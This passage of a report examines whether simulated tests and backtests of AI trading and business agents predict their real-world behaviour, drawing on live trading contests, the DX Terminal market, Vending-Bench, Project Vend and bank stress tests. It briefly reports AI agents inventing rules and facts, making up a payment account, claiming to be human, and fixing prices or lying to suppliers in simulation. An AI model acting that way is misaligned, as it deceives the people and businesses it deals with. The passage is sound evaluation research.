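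Rerunning old scenarios can't reveal a weakness that none of them tests for. If the firm also adjusts each new version of the tool until it passes, the scenarios gradually stop being a fair test. Adding a few new scenarios each time reduces both problems, though the firm can't compare their results with the old version's unless it can still run that version.

### Tools that only advise

When a tool only gives advice, what happens depends on the person who receives it, so testers have to examine the person and the tool together. Suppose a treasurer approves or refuses each transfer that a tool recommends, and one of the two is always right. A sceptical treasurer refuses 60% of the bad recommendations and 20% of the good ones. A trusting one refuses 5% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. The table shows how often the final decision is wrong:

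| Who decides | Normal times: 10% of advice is bad | Crisis: 40% of advice is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 10% | 40% |
| Tool and sceptical treasurer | 22% | 28% |
| Tool and trusting treasurer | 10.4% | 38.6% |

The sceptical treasurer does more harm than good in normal times but is valuable in a crisis. The trusting treasurer makes almost no difference in either, so a firm that relies on this approval as a safeguard has little protection. Testing the tool alone would not reveal these effects.

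Advice can also change what people are trying to achieve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Ben Green and Yiling Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,140 members of the public. In one part, participants decided on applications for government home-improvement loans, with or without an algorithm's estimate of the risk. The estimates improved people's predictions but also made them more cautious about risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A test of the algorithm's accuracy would not have shown this. The participants weren't loan officers, who might react differently, and the algorithm was much simpler than an LLM that can generate arguments for its recommendation.

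A firm can run a similar experiment by putting its own staff through a simulated crisis. It gives the tool to a randomly chosen half and includes some recommendations it knows are wrong. It then compares the two groups' final decisions and counts how many of the wrong recommendations people followed. Using an LLM to play the treasurer would be cheaper, but real people are less predictable. In *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson told PYMNTS that human customers at a real shop run by an AI agent "created all of these strange scenarios", whereas the simulated shop's customers were all AI bots.

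Staff who know they are in an exercise may check each recommendation more carefully than usual, which is the human version of evaluation awareness. They are also new to the tool, and after six months of good advice they may approve a bad transfer without reading it.

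## How well have simulated results predicted real outcomes?

Firms run simulated tests to predict how a tool will behave after deployment, so the method should be judged by whether those predictions are accurate. Few people have checked this. Most existing comparisons involve trading, and they usually cover weeks, not years.

### What would count as a correct prediction

Suppose a firm tests five AI cash-management assistants in simulation and then uses all five for a year, each in a different subsidiary. It can check whether the assistant that did best in simulation also did best in use. This matters most to a firm choosing between tools. Chance alone would put all five in the same order only once in 120 times, but a roughly similar order would be weak evidence that the simulation predicts real performance.

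The firm can also compare failure rates. If an assistant missed a payment in 4% of simulated weeks, it should miss one in about 4% of real weeks. Checking this can take years. Even if the 4% rate is right, the firm has a 13% chance of seeing no missed payments in 50 weeks. If the true rate is 8%, the firm needs about 230 weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Finally, the firm can list the failures that occurred in use and count how many the test had revealed. A test can do well on this measure and badly on the others. For example, it might reveal that an assistant trusts false news but greatly overestimate how often false news arrives. The firm could still fix the assistant before using it.

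### Published backtests on new data

The easiest comparison is to run a strategy with a good published backtest on other data. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a testing system called FINSABER for this purpose. It covers about 20 years, includes companies that later left the stock market, and charges a commission of half a cent a share, with a minimum of 99 cents an order.

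They first repeated a six-month test, from October 2022 to April 2023, that had made an LLM trading design called FinMem look good:

| Total return | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as originally reported | 61.8% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 23.3% | 31.6% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | −7.1% | 12.0% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.2% | −20.1% | 12.8% | 3.6% |
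| Buying and holding the share | −20.5% | 43.1% | −13.3% | 21.2% | 7.6% |

The reruns may differ from the original in their model and trading costs, so they don't prove the first result was luck. But most of the advantage disappeared even though the shares and dates were the same. Over the longer period, with shares picked at random, FinMem lost 0.1% a year and FinAgent, another LLM design, gained 4.5%, while buying and holding the same shares gained 6.7%.

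Wang reached a similar conclusion with newer models. For each of 91 backtest runs, he subtracted from the agent's return what it would have earned just from its exposure to the market and to common investment styles. The remainder averaged −2.3% a year, and none of the 91 results differed significantly from zero. However, the standard error of a single run's result was about 7 percentage points a year, so the test could easily have missed a fairly skilled agent.

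The two studies disagree about falling markets, which matter most for a stress test. Li and colleagues found that LLM strategies took too much risk when markets fell and lost heavily. In Wang's replay of 2022, the models' average results ranged from a gain of 1.4% to a loss of 8.4%, while an S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%. Wang's agents lost less because they kept much of their money in cash. Each managed a portfolio of up to ten stocks, whereas FinMem and FinAgent traded one stock at a time, so the design around the model may explain the different results.

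*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading algorithms from the Quantopian platform with the same algorithms' results on later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio, which is the annual return above cash divided by annual volatility, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and drawdown in the backtest predicted later performance better.

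### The best of 100 useless strategies

Selection explains why good backtests so often disappoint. Suppose a strategy has no skill, so its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Over T years, its average annual return has a standard error equal to its volatility divided by √T. Dividing by volatility gives the standard error of the Sharpe ratio:

**standard error ≈ 1 / √T**

When a strategy has no real edge, its Sharpe ratio measured over one year is roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 100 independent draws averages about 2.5, so a developer who tests 100 useless strategies should expect the best one to have a measured Sharpe ratio that would delight many investors.

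| Strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio expected in three months | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The table assumes that the strategies are independent. A hundred versions of one prompt will often make the same trades, so one is less likely to stand out by luck. If their returns have a correlation of 0.7, the expected best result among 100 in one year is about 1.4.

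Developers can easily try 100 versions of an LLM trader, because changing one sentence of the prompt may be enough to make a new one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* and found none that corrected its results for the number of versions tried. FinMem's developers, for example, chose the risk setting with the highest return in the test period itself. Running the chosen version five more times doesn't correct for this selection, because it has already happened. Of ten studies that used real prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

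Transaction costs can remove much of the remaining performance. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of the TradingAgents design on five shares, in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after them. Only 47 of the 80 trading systems surveyed by Xia and colleagues reported transaction costs.

In a stress test, too, picking the best-scoring version can make a tool look better than it is, so a firm that tries many prompts on the same crises should set some crises aside and run only the final version on them, once.

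### What live tests have found

A live test removes two weaknesses of backtests, because the developer can't have seen the outcomes and the model can't have been trained on them. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gave 21 models simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models could choose among 15 American shares, and in a separate test they bet on events on Polymarket, a prediction market.

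All 21 models gained between 1.8% and 6.3% in shares, while the S&P 500 rose about 5% over the same weeks. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money. GPT-4.1 had the best return in shares but lost 34% on Polymarket. The models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated, so a firm could not have used the ranking in one market to choose a model for the other.

To check whether the models were responding to current events, the researchers also recalculated the returns as if each decision had taken effect some days late. Delays reduced returns on Polymarket. In shares, a two-day delay improved returns very slightly, so there is little sign that the models' timing helped there.

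In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research firm Nof1, six AI models traded cryptocurrencies with real money. Each model received $10,000 on 18 October 2025 and traded for 17 days without human input, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Alibaba's Qwen won with a gain of 22.3%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports losses of 31% for Claude Sonnet, 45% for Grok, 57% for Gemini and 63% for ChatGPT.

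A second contest a few weeks later nearly reversed this order. Newer versions of Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini took the first three places, and Grok gained 12% on average across four competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI model Grok 4.2 wins Alpha Arena trading tournament*. Some of the improvement may be real, since the models had changed. Another live benchmark, *When Agents Trade* (2025), also found that no model or trading design did best across all assets.

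A few weeks of trading results are weak evidence of skill. By the formula above, a Sharpe ratio measured over 17 days of round-the-clock trading has a standard error of about 4.6. Over *LiveTradeBench*'s 50 trading days, the standard error is about 2.2, so even GPT-4.1's ratio of 2.64 in shares could easily be luck. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good for a professional, would need to trade for about eight years to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

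Short live tests are much better at measuring a model's risk than its ability to forecast prices. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, 50 of them are enough to measure volatility to within about 10%. A firm that watched a model lose 63% of its money in 17 days would have learned little about the model's forecasting ability, but it would know that the model was taking enormous risks, which is closer to the purpose of a stress test. Volatility measured in calm weeks may still be a poor predictor of the model's behavior in a crisis.

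### A trading system before and after launch

None of these studies follows one LLM tool from simulation into real use. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) does this for DX Terminal Pro, a market in memecoins, which are highly speculative cryptocurrencies. The developers first ran an earlier market with play money, then ran tests for about three weeks before launch, and then ran the live market with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. In the live market, 3,505 customers each funded an agent. All the agents used the same Qwen model, and the developers didn't change the prompt template during those 21 days.

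Before launch, the agents often justified a sale with a rule that didn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The developers reworded the prompt, tested it again and launched once the problem had nearly disappeared. A follow-up, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, gives the rate in real use:

| | In simulation | With real money |
|---|---|---|
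| Invented rules and facts | 57% of decisions to sell, reduced to 3% | 13.3% of trades at first, 6.1% after three weeks, and 41–54% of decisions not to trade |
| Control of trading activity | The highest setting traded less than the middle one until the developers fixed the prompt | Trading rose steadily with the setting, from 2.8% to 16.8% of decisions |
| Herding | Crowds formed around a few play-money tokens | 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour |

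The simulations revealed kinds of behaviour that also appeared with real money, and the repair to the activity setting still worked there. Invention was more common in live use than the final tests suggested, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The 3% from the tests covers only decisions to sell, while the live figures cover all trades and decisions to wait. The 3% may also be too low, because the developers revised the prompt 24 times and compared versions on the same scenarios, so the final prompt may have suited those scenarios unusually well.

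All of this information comes from the company that ran the market. Its tests weren't designed to forecast profits. In the market, only 16% of the agents made money, and the median account lost about half its value. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees.

The company's next system, which ran from June 2026, was a live test but still partly a simulation, because most of its agents traded with pretend money at live prices. Their orders did not move prices, and the simulator left out the regular funding charges that apply to such positions on the real exchange. It also closed losing positions later than the exchange would have. Even with these advantages, only 15% of agents were ahead over a week in August, compared with 53% of human retail traders on the same exchange.

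Barton and colleagues also used the price records to calculate what 6,400 closed positions would have earned with two automatic exits, one after a 2% loss and the other after a 4% gain. The exits would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. The calculation assumed that the exits were in place, but in one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions in the running system lacked them because a software quota had blocked the orders. The calculation also couldn't show whether thousands of automatic sales would set one another off, as the stop-loss orders did in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

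### Can developers predict rates of misbehaviour?

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues calculate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a small sample to those they would expect in a larger one. Their forecasts worked for samples up to a thousand times larger than the original.

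This is useful evidence that testers can extrapolate from many ordinary requests to rare failures. However, the larger samples were also tests. The method assumes that requests in use resemble those in the test, the assumption most likely to fail in a financial crisis. The DX Terminal comparison is statistically weaker, but its figures come from customers using real money.

### A simulated shop and a real one

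Outside trading, the best-known pairing of a simulation with a real-world test is a simulated vending business and a real office shop. Andon Labs published the simulation, Vending-Bench, in February 2025. In the original version, an agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the money. Customer purchases are calculated with a formula that includes factors such as price and season. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but in its worst run the model sold nothing.

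The following month, Andon Labs and Anthropic let a related model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which covers roughly the first month, reports that the shop lost money. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, and it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

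In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase in which the agent got newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and an AI manager. The agent lost money in far fewer weeks. Staff could still mislead it, and it almost agreed to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, a type of contract that US law bans.

| Failure | Vending-Bench | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
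| Treating false information as fact | Yes: acted as if deliveries had arrived | Yes: invented a payment account |
| Losing its grip on its role | Yes: reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime | Yes: claimed to be a person in a blue blazer |
| Selling at a loss because customers asked | No | Yes |
| Abandoning the business | Yes | No |
| Fixing prices or lying to suppliers | Yes, in later versions | Not reported |

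The simulation predicted the strangest failures well but profit poorly. Most of the differences between simulated and real results depend on which other people and programs the agent dealt with. The original simulation modeled customers with a formula, so it could not reveal that real customers would talk the agent into giving a discount. The office shop had no competing AI agents, so the agent had none to fix prices with. Testers who know what kinds of people and programs a tool will deal with can therefore make a reasonable guess about which failures their simulation will miss.

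The comparison covers only one shop, and its customers were unusual because many of Anthropic's employees enjoyed tricking the agent. An ordinary shop might see fewer attempts. We also can't tell from the comparison whether Vending-Bench ranks models correctly, because nobody ran several identical shops with different models.

### Petrol prices and interest rates

The simulated pricing games have a partial counterpart in Germany, where petrol stations began to use pricing software widely around 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that profit margins rose after stations apparently adopted the software, but not at stations without nearby competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. We would expect this if the software weakened competition, as learning programs did in Calvano's simulations.

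The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in the stations' pricing, and they didn't know how the software worked. The study therefore supports a general prediction of the simulations but doesn't validate a test of any particular tool. It also provides no evidence about LLMs.

Among policy tools, the simulated interest-rate committee has come closest to a forward test. Its first two advance forecasts were both wrong, but two are too few to judge it.

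### What happened after banks were tested

Bank stress tests have a longer record. They usually forecast losses instead of an AI tool's decisions, but they also rely on a scenario and a model of its effects, and either can be wrong. For example, a model might predict that a bank will lose £20 million if house prices fall by 10%, but prices then fall by 30% and the bank loses £90 million. Testers can look for the source of the error by running the old model with the 30% fall. A result of £85 million would show that most of the error came from using too mild a scenario, while £40 million would show that the model was wrong as well.

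The model and the scenario were both wrong in the stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that bought or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Their regulator used a simulated ten-year housing and interest-rate shock to decide how much capital they needed, and it still considered them adequately capitalised in 2008. That September the government took control of both companies, and it eventually provided about $190 billion. The economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen later reconstructed the part of the model that predicted mortgage defaults. The regulator had left that part's parameters unchanged while the capital rule was in force, although lending had changed. Its house-price scenario was also too mild.

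European bank stress tests missed serious problems mainly because of what their scenarios left out. In July 2010, supervisors tested 91 banks, and seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later, Ireland needed an €85 billion international rescue, including up to €35 billion for its banks. In July 2011, eight of 90 banks failed a new test. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably but had to be broken up that October. Neither test included a default by a euro-area government, which was what investors feared. The tests also measured capital, while Dexia's immediate problem was that other institutions stopped lending to it.

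Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next. The bank's first Federal Reserve stress test wasn't due until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, since the severe scenario for 2022 had interest rates falling.

The bank repeatedly failed its own internal tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure. Managers responded partly by switching to assumptions that gave better results. A study that looked only at whether official tests had predicted the failure would count this as a miss by stress testing, even though at least one test had worked and managers had overruled it.

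### When a correct warning looks wrong

Supervisors often reply that a stress test estimates what would happen in a particular scenario and doesn't forecast that the scenario will occur. This is a fair defence of a model that gives the right losses for a recession that never comes. It is a weaker defence of the tests used in Europe, because such estimates are useful only if the scenarios are well chosen, and the European scenarios left out a danger that was already worrying investors.

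A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. In 2009 American supervisors stress-tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion or so in extra capital. None of the 19 collapsed afterward. We can't conclude that the supervisors were wrong about the ten, because the extra capital may have saved them. Government support and a recovering economy probably helped too.

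The same difficulty arises whenever a firm repairs an AI tool after a bad test. The firm can partly avoid it by running the old version on the same live data as the new one, without letting it send orders. If the old version tries to move £16 million into a fund that then suspends withdrawals, the test was right. This method works best for small decisions. It can't show how a hundred copies of the old tool would have moved prices, since none of their orders reach the market.

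### Strong, weak and absent evidence

The evidence differs greatly depending on what one wants to predict:

| Prediction | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The best of many backtests will do worse later | Strong | Statistical theory, FINSABER and the Quantopian study agree |
| Failures in simulation will also occur in use | Weak but encouraging | A few cases, including DX Terminal and Project Vend |
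| Tools will keep the same ranking | Weak, mostly unfavourable | Rankings changed between markets and contests |
| Tools will fail as often in use as in tests | Very weak | One close comparison, with different measures |
| A tool will behave in a real crisis as it did in a simulated one | Absent | No published comparison |

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how the same AI tool behaved in a simulated financial crisis and in a real one. Wang's agents sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash, but only in a replay of it. The DX Terminal agents traded in a real market, and in 3,878 episodes at least ten of them sold the same token within ten minutes. However, that market was small, its tokens were very volatile, and nobody had forecast the episodes.

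Some firms could start with data they already have. American shares fell by almost 9% from their peak during 2026, with a sell-off in March. A firm whose tool was trading then could run the version it used through a simulated fall of the same size and compare the simulated orders with the real ones. A 9% fall is far short of a crisis, but if the simulation couldn't reproduce the tool's behaviour in March, its results for a 40% fall would deserve little trust.
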